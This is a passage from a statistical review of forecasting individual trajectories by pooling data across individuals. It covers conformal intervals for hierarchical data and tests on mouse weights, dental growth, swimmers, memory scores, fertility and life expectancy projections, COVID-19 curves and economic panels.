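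Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, add a small correction to the averaging method to guarantee its coverage. With K calibration individuals, each gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among their readings, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely large error that stands in for the new individual. Coverage is then at least the stated level, and at most 2/(K + 1) above it if there are no ties. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration individuals. In a simulation with a target of 80%, the correction raised coverage from 77% to 86% and made the intervals about a quarter wider when there were ten calibration groups, but made little difference when there were 50.

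### When some of the individual's readings are known

For a person who already has readings, Dunn and colleagues apply conformal prediction to that person's record alone. This requires more than 1/α − 1 readings, where α is the permitted miss rate, so a 90% interval needs at least ten readings and a 95% interval at least 20. The median British cystic fibrosis patient has nine, too few for either. Measuring errors from a James–Stein estimate instead of the person's own average narrowed the intervals when readings were very noisy, but didn't reduce the number of readings required.

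The method in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) does lower it. The method uses half of the new individual's readings to adjust the forecast and the other half, together with other individuals' readings, to set the width. An unfinished record isn't exchangeable with finished ones, so the method picks another individual with a longer record at random and treats the new individual's record as if it will reach the same length. The readings that are still missing count as infinitely large errors. Average coverage is at least the stated level.

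They simulated 20 reference groups with 21 readings each and a target of 90%:

| Readings from the new group | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.4% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Average width | 34.2 | 27.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 13.6 |

Lee and colleagues' method ignores the new group's readings, and its intervals were 33.5 wide throughout. The improvement is large, but the intervals are still much wider than normal 90% intervals would be if the group's mean and noise were known, which would average about 4.6. One reason is that the forecast gives the group's own average a weight of at most one half, although ten readings determine that average quite precisely in this simulation. At a target of 95%, the intervals were infinite until the new group had 14 readings.

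Mallick and colleagues also forecast the incomes of recent immigrants in areas of California. With 20 earlier respondents from an area, the average interval width fell from about $523,000 to $175,000, and coverage was 93.8%.

These guarantees assume that the order of readings within a group doesn't matter. That is reasonable for residents of an area, but not for a patient whose lungs are getting worse. That patient's next reading will tend to be lower than the earlier ones. For longitudinal forecasts, treating each person's whole record as one case is safer. The clinic cuts other patients' records at a comparable point, forecasts each patient as far ahead as needed, and ranks one error per patient. The 19 patients in Duan and colleagues' test would be just enough for a 95% interval. Its half-width would be the largest of their 19 errors.

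*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) takes this approach for patients with irregular visits, treating each person's characteristics, visit times and measurements as one exchangeable unit. *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) forecasts the rest of a partly observed curve. In one of its simulations, the average interval width fell from 0.297 to 0.258 as the observed share of the curve rose from a quarter to three quarters. Coverage was about 98% against a target of 90%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

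Patients who leave before the forecast date also pose a problem, because their errors are unknown and dropping them could bias the ranking. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (November 2026) addresses this for outcomes such as days spent out of hospital. An incomplete record can sometimes show whether the outcome lies inside an interval. For example, a patient who has already spent 40 days in hospital this year can't finish the year with fewer than 30. The method uses such cases and gives more weight to those that were likely to be lost from follow-up. In simulations, this made the intervals narrower at similar coverage.

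### What conformal intervals leave open

Conformal guarantees are also averages over individuals, so they don't ensure coverage for the patients with unusual slopes in the earlier example. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that, without further assumptions, no method with intervals of finite width can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous characteristic, such as age. If each person has several independent measurements, however, Lee and colleagues can guarantee that the average squared miss rate across people's recorded characteristics is at most α², which is 0.01 for 90% intervals. This rules out a method that always misses the same 10% of people, because its average squared miss rate would be 0.10. The guarantee makes the intervals only slightly wider if the underlying model is accurate, but much wider if it is poor.

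*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines the same weakness in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease: coverage can be too low in a subgroup even when the overall guarantee holds. One remedy is to set the interval width separately for each subgroup, which guarantees coverage for the subgroup as a whole. Each subgroup needs at least 19 calibration patients for a finite 95% interval, so a clinic with 60 such patients could distinguish at most three subgroups. The clinic also has to define the subgroups by something it can observe, such as age or the fitted slope, because it doesn't know anyone's true slope.

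## Forecasting tests on patients, growth and athletes

A test isolates the effect of pooling only if the two forecasts it compares are otherwise the same. Most published tests also change the shape of the curve, the predictors or the prior mean, so a large drop in error may come mostly from those changes rather than from the other individuals' data.

### Mice and parabolas

One of the oldest tests is also one of the cleanest. Rao (1983), in *Prediction of Future Observations in Polynomial Growth Curve Models*, used the weights of 13 male mice at three-day intervals from day 3 to day 21, and forecast each mouse's seventh weight from the first six. With a separate polynomial for each mouse, the degree of the polynomial made an enormous difference:

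| Degree of the polynomial | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors, 13 mice | 1.791 | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.175 | 0.599 | 7.470 |

The fifth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all six weights but gave the worst forecasts. If the noise in each weight is independent, the noise variance of the polynomial's forecast is 923 times that of a single weight, compared with 3.2 times for a parabola.

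Rao then used an empirical Bayes rule to pull the parabola's three coefficients for each mouse toward their averages across all 13 mice. This reduced the squared error by 9%, from 0.1042 to 0.0951. This comparison does isolate the effect of pooling, because both forecasts use the same curve, data and target.

But the size of the gain is doubtful. Refitting the unpooled parabolas to the weights Rao printed gives an error of 0.097 instead of 0.104, a discrepancy almost as large as the gain. Rao also chose the parabola because it forecast the seventh weights best, so hindsight lowered both errors.

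Two other shrinkage methods didn't improve the forecasts. A James–Stein rule applied to each coefficient separately gave an error of 0.1044, and ridge regression gave 0.1047. Rao points out that a method can estimate the coefficients better on average and still do no better on a particular combination of them, such as a forecast.

### The last few observations

Rao (1987), in *Prediction of Future Observations in Growth Curve Models*, compared a wider range of methods, including regression, polynomial curves, and Bayesian and empirical Bayes estimates, on three datasets. Rao left out one individual at a time and used the rest to help forecast that individual. Rao found that, in general, the last few observations, or a few summaries of the past, contain much of the information for forecasting.

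The regression methods predict a later measurement directly from earlier ones, without fitting a growth curve. They pool information by estimating the coefficients from other individuals. *Dynamic child growth prediction* (Ivanescu, Crainiceanu and Checkley, 2017) starts with simple regressions of this kind and moves to ones that treat a child's growth history as a whole curve.

The 1983 mouse weights allow a small test of the same idea. The table below shows a new calculation from those weights, not a result that Rao reported. The test forecasts the day 21 weight of each mouse in turn.

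| Sum of squared errors, by day of the last known weight | Day 9 | Day 15 | Day 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last weight, unchanged | 2.162 | 0.324 | 0.128 |
| Last weight, plus the mouse's own latest gain continued | 1.083 | 0.394 | 0.055 |
| Average day-21 weight of the other 12 mice | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Last weight, plus the other mice's average later gain | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Regression on the last weight, estimated from the other mice | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

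Forecasting each mouse's day-21 weight as its day-18 weight plus the other mice's average gain gives about a third of the error of Rao's pooled parabolas. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the other mice's day-21 weights, which Rao's method didn't use. Without them, adding the average gain of all 13 mice over the previous three days to the day-18 weight still gives an error of 0.040. Starting from the last weight therefore matters more here than pooling the parabolas.

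Pooling still helps at this short horizon, but only in estimating the expected change. Using the shared gain from the previous three days instead of the mouse's own reduces the error from 0.055 to 0.040 (27%). Pooling adds little to the estimate of the mouse's present level, because the last weight measures it well.

In forecasts made from day 9, the expected change makes up most of the predicted value, and a mouse's own early growth predicts that change poorly. Extending the early growth in a straight line gives more than ten times the error of adding the other mice's later gain. Knowing that young mice grow more slowly as they approach weaning would rule out the straight line, but that knowledge also comes from other mice.

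The mouse's own record still helps over these 12 days, since forecasting from the average of the other mice gives twice the error. But adding the others' later gain to the mouse's first weight, from day 3, gives an error of 0.261, which is worse than ignoring the mouse's record.

In the regressions, for every unit by which a mouse was above average on day 9, it was 1.8 units above average on day 21. From day 15 or 18, the factor is 0.8. A mouse's deviation can therefore grow at one age and shrink at another, which the simple covariance functions described earlier would not capture. With only 13 mice, though, the differences between the last two rows of the table could easily be due to chance.

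### Children's growth

How a model represents memory can matter as much as pooling. Lee and Geisser (1995), in *On the Prediction of Growth Curves*, review a test on dental measurements of 11 girls and 15 boys at ages 8, 10, 12 and 14. They left out a sixteenth boy with suspicious values. The task was to forecast each child's measurement at 14 from that child's first three measurements and the other children's full records.

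All the forecasts used the other children's data and the same straight-line population curves, but they made different assumptions about how a child's deviations at different ages are related:

| Covariance structure | Mean squared error, mm² | Mean absolute error, mm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal correlation between all ages | 2.196 | 1.206 |
| Unrestricted | 2.128 | 1.144 |
| Random coefficients plus independent remaining variation | 2.035 | 1.127 |
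| Correlation that fades with time (autoregressive) | 1.354 | 0.940 |

This test compares correlation structures but doesn't measure the effect of pooling, because none of its forecasts used the child's record alone. The measurements are public, so forecasts of that kind are easy to calculate. Fitting a separate straight line to each child's record gives a mean squared error of 2.36. Pooling reduces this by 7% with equal correlations and by 43% with the autoregressive structure.

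The autoregressive model does well because it relies mainly on the latest measurement. A much simpler forecast works in almost the same way. It adds the average later gain of the other children of the same sex to the child's measurement at 12, and its error is 1.38. Repeating the last measurement unchanged gives an error of 4.40, since most children were still growing. As with the mice, a good short-range forecast starts from the individual's own level and uses the population to estimate the change.

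Growth forecasts over longer horizons have to rely more on population data. *A Prediction of Individual Growth of Height* uses data from 548 Japanese girls to build a prior for the parameters of a lifetime growth curve, then forecasts each girl's later height from measurements taken in her first six years. It reports that the forecasts made at age six approximate the later measurements well enough to be useful. Early childhood measurements contain little direct information about when the pubertal growth spurt will happen, so that part of the forecast has to come mostly from the prior.

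### French swimmers

The test of Magma on French swimmers produced the most impressive reduction in error. Leroy and colleagues forecast the last 20% of each swimmer's 100 metres freestyle times between the ages of 10 and 20.

| | Swimmers tested | MSE, Magma | MSE, individual Gaussian process | RMSE, Magma | RMSE, individual Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 692 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 1.9 s | 5.0 s |
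| Men | 3,150 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 1.9 s | 4.7 s |

With this many swimmers, chance can't explain the difference. But the individual process had the same prior mean of zero as in the simulation, so its forecasts drifted toward zero seconds. Suppose a swimmer has one known time of 60 seconds, and the correlation between that time and the time on the forecast date is 0.92. Ignoring noise, the process predicts 0.92 × 60 = 55.2 seconds. If the swimmer hasn't improved, that is 4.8 seconds too fast, about the same as the typical error in the test.

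The individual process also forecast some swimmers much worse than others. Its squared errors for women had a mean of 25.3 and a standard deviation of 97.6, so a few very bad forecasts account for much of the average. We would expect this if the process drifted furthest for swimmers with long gaps before their hidden races.

Magma therefore had the advantages of other swimmers' data and a realistic prior mean. Giving the competing model the swimmer's own average time as its prior mean would have removed most of the second advantage.

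Leroy and colleagues did not test the swimmer's last time as a forecast either, or the last time plus the average improvement at that age. Most of the hidden races came near the end of a record, when many swimmers were probably improving slowly, so the last time could be a hard forecast to improve on. An error of 1.9 seconds shows that Magma's forecasts are reasonable, but not how much of their accuracy comes from pooling.

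### Memory tests in older adults

Sahakyan and Elvevåg (2026), in *From population norms to personalized trajectories*, forecast older people's scores on a word-recall test, which range from 0 to 20. Their method, PRISM, starts from a prior based on a person's characteristics and updates it with each new score. They used data from 30,664 people in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that tests its participants every two years, and reserved 4,600 for the final evaluation.

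The prior comes from 24 characteristics recorded at the first visit, such as age, education and health. An Explainable Boosting Machine learns a separate curve for each characteristic's effect and adds the effects. This makes the prior more personal than a single population mean, since two people of the same age can start with quite different expected scores.

PRISM then applies the familiar shrinkage formula. The prior has a standard deviation of 2.86 points and the noise in a single score is 1.78 points, so the weight on the first score is

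2.86² / (2.86² + 1.78²) = 0.72

This 72% is probably too high. The figure of 2.86 measures how far people's observed first scores were from the predictions, so it already includes the noise. Subtracting the noise variance of 3.2 from 8.2 (the square of 2.86) leaves a between-individual variance of 5.0 and a weight of 61%. Using 72% instead of 61% raises the expected squared error in the person's estimated level by only about 5%.

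Older scores have less influence. A score from t years ago has exp(−0.2t) times the weight of a new one, which is 67% after two years. Sahakyan and Elvevåg chose the rate of 0.2 because it gave the lowest error when predicting the next score in a separate group of participants.

They repeated the procedure in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study with roughly yearly visits and a different memory test. The best rate there averaged 0.96, so a two-year-old score keeps only about 15% of its weight. Because the best rate differs between studies, a clinic shouldn't copy it from another study. Old scores lose weight over time but the prior does not, so the prior keeps some influence however long the record is. With regular visits, its share levels off at about 11% in the American survey and 19% in ADNI.

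PRISM's forecast for the next visit is its current estimate, with no further decline added. Suppose someone scores 12, 11, 10 and 9 at four visits, each two years apart. The plain average is 10.5, and PRISM's time-weighted average is 10.0 before it adds the prior. If the decline continues, the next score will be 8. PRISM tracks a decline faster than a plain average does, but the last score, 9, would be a closer forecast.

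### What PRISM's comparisons measure

PRISM had a lower mean absolute error at every visit than two simple forecasts: the average score for people of the same age group, education and sex, and the average of the person's own earlier scores. The differences were largest at the first few visits and modest at some later ones.

The published variances give an idea of how much improvement is possible after one score. If the person's memory doesn't change before the next visit, and errors are normally distributed, the expected errors are:

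| Forecast after one score | Expected MAE, in points |
|---|---|
| Prior from the 24 characteristics alone | 2.3 |
| The person's first score alone | 2.0 |
| PRISM, with a weight of 72% | 1.8 |
| The person's true level, known exactly | 1.4 |

Pooling therefore reduces the expected error by about 9% compared with using the first score alone. A larger gain is hardly possible, because most of the remaining error is noise in the next score.

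The comparison Sahakyan and Elvevåg ran isolates the effect of pooling only when a person has one score. The person's average then equals their last value, and there are no older scores to discount. PRISM differs from that average only by adding the prior, so its advantage comes from other people's data. At later visits, PRISM's discounting of old scores could explain some or all of its advantage. A time-weighted average without the prior would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one, or a last-value forecast.

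PRISM detected decline better than a mixed-effects model with a random level and slope for each person, especially at early visits. Detecting decline meant distinguishing people whose cognitive category had worsened since the start from those who had stayed stable. The comparison covered only this task and didn't measure the mixed-effects model's forecast errors, so it doesn't show that PRISM forecasts scores better.

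The detection test also gave PRISM an advantage. According to the supplementary methods, PRISM's score combined the probability of a downward slope with the probability that the person's level was below the expected baseline. The mixed-effects model's score used only its estimated slope, although the model also estimates a level. Slopes are especially uncertain in short records, so this choice would worsen the mixed-effects model's results most at early visits.

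PRISM flagged 31% of people with sustained decline in the American survey, and 41% in ADNI, before their category first worsened. Sahakyan and Elvevåg tuned the alarm to leave at least 70% of stable people unflagged, so it can also give many false warnings.

### The TADPOLE challenge

ADNI also supplied the data for TADPOLE, an open forecasting contest. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes existed, which makes it a stronger test in one respect. Thirty-three teams entered 92 algorithms, which forecast the diagnosis, a cognitive test score and the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles for 219 people, month by month over five years.

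After the first year of follow-up, the organisers reported that the best entries clearly beat simple benchmarks on diagnosis and ventricle volume, but no single entry was significantly better than random guessing on the cognitive score. This may be partly because ventricle volume changes slowly and scans measure it precisely, while cognitive scores vary a lot between visits.

The contest doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The entries ranged from linear regression to neural networks and disease-progression models, and used different combinations of scans, spinal-fluid tests and clinical data. Nearly all learned from other patients in some way, so their ranking mainly compares ways of pooling.

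### Blood tests after radiotherapy

Magma has also been tested on patients' blood levels of IGF-1, a hormone that doctors use to diagnose growth hormone deficiency. *Towards Gaussian processes modelling to study the late effects of radiotherapy* (Davey, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) used a small dataset of 149 readings from 31 young people treated for brain tumours, eight of whom were used for testing.

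The average RMSE was 31.9 ng/ml when all patients shared the same covariance settings and 27.4 when each had separate ones, but shared settings gave lower errors for six of the eight patients. Separate settings had the lower average because of two patients who each had one reading for training and one for testing. Their errors were 46 and 57 with shared settings, and 0.02 and 5.5 with separate ones. An error of 0.02 on a single reading is mostly luck, so the lower average is no reason to abandon shared settings.

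For each test patient, Davey and colleagues used a random half of the readings to predict the other half. This suits their purpose of filling gaps in old records to compare patients at the same time points, but it doesn't test forecasting. They also didn't compare Magma with a model that used each patient's readings alone.

### Record length, horizon and baseline

The test with the weakest baseline shows the largest reduction in error. When the baseline is the same kind of forecast made without data from the other individuals, pooling reduces squared error by 7% to 43%. The second row of the table and the baseline for the dental measurements come from the new calculations above.

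| Test | Record before the forecast | Horizon | Baseline | Effect on error | Isolates pooling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse weights, parabolas | 6 weights over 15 days | 3 days | Parabola from the mouse's own weights | Squared error 9% lower | Yes |
| Mouse weights, latest gain | 6 weights over 15 days | 3 days | The mouse's own latest gain | Squared error 27% lower | Yes |
| Dental measurements | 3 readings over 4 years | 2 years | The child's own straight line | Squared error 7% to 43% lower, depending on the assumed memory | Mostly |
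| Swimming times | First 80% of results | Last 20% of results | Gaussian process with a mean of zero seconds | Squared error 83% to 85% lower | No |
| Word recall | One or more scores | One visit, usually 2 years | The person's own average score | Absolute error lower at every visit | Only after the first score |
| TADPOLE | Varied | First year of follow-up | Simple benchmarks | Better on two of three outcomes | No |
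| IGF-1 | Half of the readings, chosen at random | Mostly gaps within the record | None | Unknown | No |

The clean comparisons are all small and cover only forecasts of the next measurement. The cystic fibrosis test forecast further ahead but did not include a forecast from the patient's own record alone. The mouse weights suggest that pooling would have a larger advantage over such a forecast at longer horizons, as long as the other individuals' later course is known. Researchers could test this directly in a registry with long records by forecasting the same patients one, three and five years ahead. They could compare the pooled model with the last reading, the patient's own trend, and the last reading plus the average change in other patients.

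## Forecasting tests on countries and economic panels

Forecasts for countries reach much further ahead than those in the tests on mice and children, because demographers project populations to the end of the century. Economic data provide hundreds of series with more than a hundred forecasts each.

### How other countries' past enters a fertility forecast

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a given period. In many countries it started at six or seven, fell over several decades and settled near or below two. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, modelled this pattern with United Nations estimates for 196 countries in five-year periods from 1950 to 2010. No country had more than 11 five-year changes during its decline,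 which is very little data for fitting a curve with five parameters.

During the decline, fertility f in country c follows

f(t + 1) = f(t) − g(θ_c, f(t)) + ε(t)

The decline function g gives the expected fall in fertility over the next five years. This fall is small when the decline begins, rises to a maximum pace and shrinks again as fertility gets low. The parameters θ_c set the starting level, the end level, the maximum pace and the levels at which the decline speeds up and slows down. The random term ε(t) has a lasting effect because the next fall depends on the level the country has reached.

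For each parameter, the model estimates a world distribution from all countries together and uses it as every country's prior. Thailand and India had records long enough to show how fast their fertility declined at its peak, about 1 child per five years in Thailand and about 0.4 in India. Mozambique's decline had only begun, so its curve remained uncertain, with a maximum pace anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

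Because g depends on the level of fertility and not on the year, the model compares countries at the same fertility level. Data from Thailand when it had four children per woman help forecast fertility in Mozambique, which will reach that level decades later. Similarly, in the cystic fibrosis registry, data from older patients help forecast the later part of a young patient's curve.

For countries that have finished the fertility decline, Alkema and colleagues use an autoregressive model in which the gap between the fertility rate and 2.1 children per woman shrinks to 0.906 of its size every five years. Half of the gap remains after 35 years. Italy's rate was 1.38 in 2005–2010, which gives a forecast of 2.1 − 0.72 × 0.906⁸ = 1.77 forty years later, almost the same as the published median of 1.76.

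This part of the model uses complete pooling because all countries share the factor and the target. The factor comes from 52 changes in 20 countries. The target of 2.1 was fixed in advance. Only the United States had returned to that level after falling well below it.

According to the UN Population Division (2020), the United Nations has used a hierarchical model for fertility since the 2010 revision of *World Population Prospects*. The latest edition (United Nations, 2024) covers 237 countries or areas, with projections to 2100.

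### Errors and coverage

Alkema and colleagues tested the model by fitting it separately to data up to 1980 and up to 1995, then forecasting the later periods. The table shows RMSEs calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Data until | Forecast for | RMSE, children per woman | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Countries below the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
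| 1980 | 1980–1985 | 0.33 | 78% | 94% | 51% |
| 1980 | 1995–2000 | 0.77 | 72% | 87% | 62% |
| 1980 | 2005–2010 | 0.77 | 78% | 94% | 61% |
| 1995 | 1995–2000 | 0.26 | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| 1995 | 2000–2005 | 0.41 | 75% | 93% | 63% |
| 1995 | 2005–2010 | 0.46 | 84% | 95% | 61% |

Coverage is good for forecasts up to 30 years ahead. But from 1995 onward, fertility was below the median forecast in about two thirds of countries. If the errors of 150 countries were independent, this share would rarely differ from 50% by more than 8 percentage points, but fertility fell faster than expected in many countries at once.

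The test shows that the intervals are about the right width. It doesn't measure what pooling contributed, because it includes no forecasts based only on a country's own record or only on the world curve.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the estimates of past fertility. For China, the official fertility rate for 2005–2010 was 1.77, while several studies put the true rate at about 1.5. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2022) describes a later version of the software that includes this uncertainty.

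### Late and stalled transitions

The main objection to this model is that countries whose fertility started to fall late may not follow the earlier ones. Their fertility may fall more slowly or stall at four or five children per woman. Also, only countries whose fertility fell early or quickly had reached low levels by 2010, so all the data for the end of the curve came from them, much as the late part of a registry's mean curve comes from the healthiest patients.

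Alkema and colleagues answer the first part by arguing that the model allows for slow decline. The United Nations previously chose one of three standard curves for each country, and none of them was slow enough for Mozambique. In the hierarchical model, a slow start to the decline lowers the estimate of its maximum pace, which slows the rest of the curve. The median forecast for Mozambique in 2045–2050 was 2.6 children per woman, compared with 2.4 under the old method. The US Census Bureau projected 3.2, which is inside the model's 80% interval of 1.85 to 3.42.

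They also considered pooling countries by region, which might have helped with Africa's late fertility declines, but decided against it because neighbouring countries can differ greatly. For example, fertility fell quickly in Zimbabwe but slowly in neighbouring Mozambique.

These replies work better for slow transitions than for stalled ones. The random term can interrupt a decline for a while, but the model assumes that every country eventually reaches an end level between 1 and 2.5 children. It also discards simulated futures in which fertility rises above its starting level, to exclude transitions that never take off. These assumptions stay fixed regardless of the data, and the forecasting test barely tested them because it left out countries whose decline hadn't begun by the forecast date.

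Choosing whom to pool with is easier within a country. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland, 2018) compared methods on regional data from 47 countries. The best forecasts came from multiplying the national projection by a slowly changing factor for each region. A region 10% above the national rate would thus stay about 10% above it for some time, while following the national trend.

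### Life expectancy

*Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries* (Raftery, Chunn and colleagues, 2013) applied the same idea to men's life expectancy in 158 countries. The expected five-year gain is largest for countries whose current life expectancy is in the middle of the range and smaller for those at either end.

The model, fitted to data up to 1995, produced 316 forecasts for the next ten years. The mean absolute error was 1.07 years, compared with 1.86 for the United Nations' previous method. The 80% intervals covered 82% of outcomes, and the 95% intervals covered 92%.

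The old method also pooled data across countries, so the 42% reduction in error measures the difference between two ways of combining a country's record with the world's, not the effect of pooling. In that method, an analyst looked at a country's recent progress and picked one of five curves, which summarised the experience of fast, medium and slow countries. Part of the error came from the curves themselves. For Japan, the replication of the old method predicted that life expectancy would level off immediately, but it kept rising.

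Raftery and colleagues excluded countries with a generalised HIV/AIDS epidemic, including 38 in Africa. This made the remaining countries more nearly exchangeable but removed the largest shared shock of the period from the test. When they added 21 countries with an HIV prevalence below 4%, the mean absolute error rose only to 1.2 years, but the worst-affected countries remained outside the model.

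The prior matters most for countries that are still early on the curve. A United Nations technical paper on the 2017 revision found that projections for countries with low life expectancy were more sensitive to changes in the priors.

### Infection curves in 40 countries

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test with a better baseline. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, used cumulative confirmed cases in 40 countries from 22 January to 14 May 2020. They described each country's total with a Richards curve, an S-shaped growth curve:

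f(t) = θ₁ [1 + ξ exp(−θ₂(t − θ₃))]^(−1/ξ)

The final number of cases is θ₁, the growth rate is θ₂, and θ₃ shifts the curve in time. The parameter ξ changes its shape, and ξ = 1 gives the ordinary logistic curve.

Early in an epidemic, the logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, and the data determine only the growth rate and the product θ₁exp(−θ₂θ₃). With a growth rate of 0.2 per day, an epidemic that will end at 10,000 cases looks the same at first as one that will end at 100,000 and reach its midpoint 11.5 days later. Forecasters can't distinguish the two from a country's own early data, but countries whose curves have already flattened provide some information about where such curves end.

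Lee and colleagues fitted the curve to each country separately and to all countries together in two hierarchical models, one of which included country characteristics as covariates. They hid the last 2 to 28 days of data and compared the mean squared errors of the forecasts for those days. Both hierarchical models forecast better than the separate fits at every horizon, and their advantage tended to grow as the horizon lengthened. Adding covariates made little difference.

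This comparison isolates the effect of pooling well, because all three models use the same curve and data. It supports the expectation that a country's own record is less adequate for forecasting further ahead. However, the errors are measured in numbers of cases, so large epidemics dominate the average. The United States had 5.6 times as many cases as Russia, which had the second most. The same percentage error therefore counts about 32 times as much for the United States, and the result could mostly reflect a few countries. All the forecasts also ended on the same day, in the first wave.

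The model estimated a final total of 1.76 million cases for the United States, but the country passed that number within weeks. The model used a Richards curve, which rises once and then flattens. In May 2020, the other countries' records contained little evidence against that pattern, and pooling could not add information about patterns that no country had yet experienced.

### Gaussian processes with a shared epidemic

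Bouranis, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics*, avoid choosing a shape for the curve. Like Magma, their model adds a shared Gaussian process μ(t) and a separate one for each population's deviation. The share of the variance that comes from the common process is

ρ = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_x²)

where σ_μ² is the variance of the shared process and σ_x² that of the deviations. If ρ is near 1, all populations follow nearly the same path. If it is 0, they are independent and their records say nothing about one another's path.

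In simulations with ten series, they compared this model with independent Gaussian processes. The table shows the RMSE of forecasts one week ahead, averaged over 50 datasets, for models in which all series share the same covariance settings.

| Simulated data | Shared process | Independent processes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dependence, ρ = 0.67 | 1.200 | 1.235 |
| Weak dependence, ρ = 0.09 | 1.184 | 1.185 |
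| No dependence | 1.264 | 1.264 |

Even with strong dependence, the shared process reduced the RMSE by only 3%. Without dependence, it didn't make the forecasts less accurate, because the model could estimate ρ as close to zero. Ten series are too few to estimate ρ precisely. When the true value was 0.67, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.31 and 0.82.

Bouranis and colleagues then forecast the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, in 11 European countries in early 2022. The shared process reduced the RMSE on the logarithmic scale by 6%, from 0.0147 to 0.0138, when each country had its own covariance settings, and by 5% when all countries had the same settings.

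The choice of covariance function mattered far more. Replacing Brownian motion with a smooth squared-exponential function reduced the RMSE by at least 85%, with or without a shared process. The observed values were themselves smoothed estimates from another model, which favours smooth forecasts. The test also had only six forecast dates.

They also fitted the model to deaths in four age groups in England during 2020. The shared process greatly improved predictions of left-out observations with Brownian motion, where ρ was 0.92, but brought no improvement with the smooth covariance function. These predictions mostly fill gaps, so they are weak evidence about forecasting. Shared and independent processes predicted about equally well for outbreaks of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, on islands in French Polynesia and the West Indies.

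Gains are likely to be small here because all countries in these epidemics are at the same date, so nobody has observed next week's value of μ(t). The other countries' records only help to estimate where the shared process is now and how quickly it changes. In the fertility model, by contrast, some countries have already gone through stages that others have yet to reach.

### Economic panels

Economists call data on many units over several periods a panel. In an early test from 1987, Garcia-Ferrer and colleagues forecast yearly output growth in nine industrial countries for 1974 to 1981. They found that pooling the countries' data tended to give more accurate forecasts than using a separate equation for each country. The test was small, and the period included two oil crises.

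Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) run a much larger test in *Forecasting with panel data*. Each series has its own regression of next period's value on several predictors. The forecaster can estimate the coefficients separately for each series, with complete pooling, or with empirical Bayes.

Their theory extends the earlier comparison of the three kinds of pooling to forecasts with predictors. Individual estimation adds an error of h/T to the noise, where T is the number of periods. Complete pooling adds an error Δ, which comes from true differences between the coefficients and doesn't shrink as T grows. With one predictor x that does not depend on past noise, and a noise variance of σ²,

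h = σ² [1 + (x − x̄)²/s²]

Here x̄ and s are the predictor's average and standard deviation in the record. Estimation error is therefore five times as large when the predictor is two standard deviations from its average as when it is at its average. Data from other units are most useful in unusual conditions, provided those units respond similarly to those conditions.

Simulations with 100 series show how record length and true differences interact. The figures are mean squared errors relative to individual estimation, with the predictor one standard deviation from its average:

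| | 20 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal slopes, different levels** | | | |
| Complete pooling | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.945 | 0.979 |
| **Very different slopes and levels** | | | |
| Complete pooling | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.995 |

Complete pooling is best with 20 periods and equal slopes, because it doesn't have to estimate how much slopes differ. When records are long and slopes differ, complete pooling has over 50% more error than individual estimation. Empirical Bayes is never worse than individual estimation here, but after 100 periods it is hardly better.

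### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods on quarterly house price growth in 362 American metropolitan areas and monthly inflation in 187 categories of consumer prices. Each forecast was one period ahead and used data from the previous 60 periods. They made 128 forecasts for each area and up to 599 for each price category.

| | Average squared error, relative to individual estimation | Series forecast better than by individual estimation | Series for which the method was the worst of eight |
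|---|---|---|---|
| **House prices** | | | |
| Individual estimation | 1 | | 57% |
| Complete pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 16% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% |
| **Consumer prices** | | | |
| Individual estimation | 1 | | 44% |
| Complete pooling | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |

Reductions of 10% to 12% are about as large as they could be. Estimation error increases the squared forecast error by a proportion of the noise variance roughly equal to the number of coefficients divided by the number of periods. The house price regression has five coefficients, so with 60 periods the increase is 5/60, and knowing the coefficients perfectly would lower the squared error by about 8%. For consumer prices, with seven coefficients, the reduction would be about 10%. The remaining error is future noise. The observed gains slightly exceed these rough limits, perhaps because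 conditions in the forecast period were often unlike those in the record.

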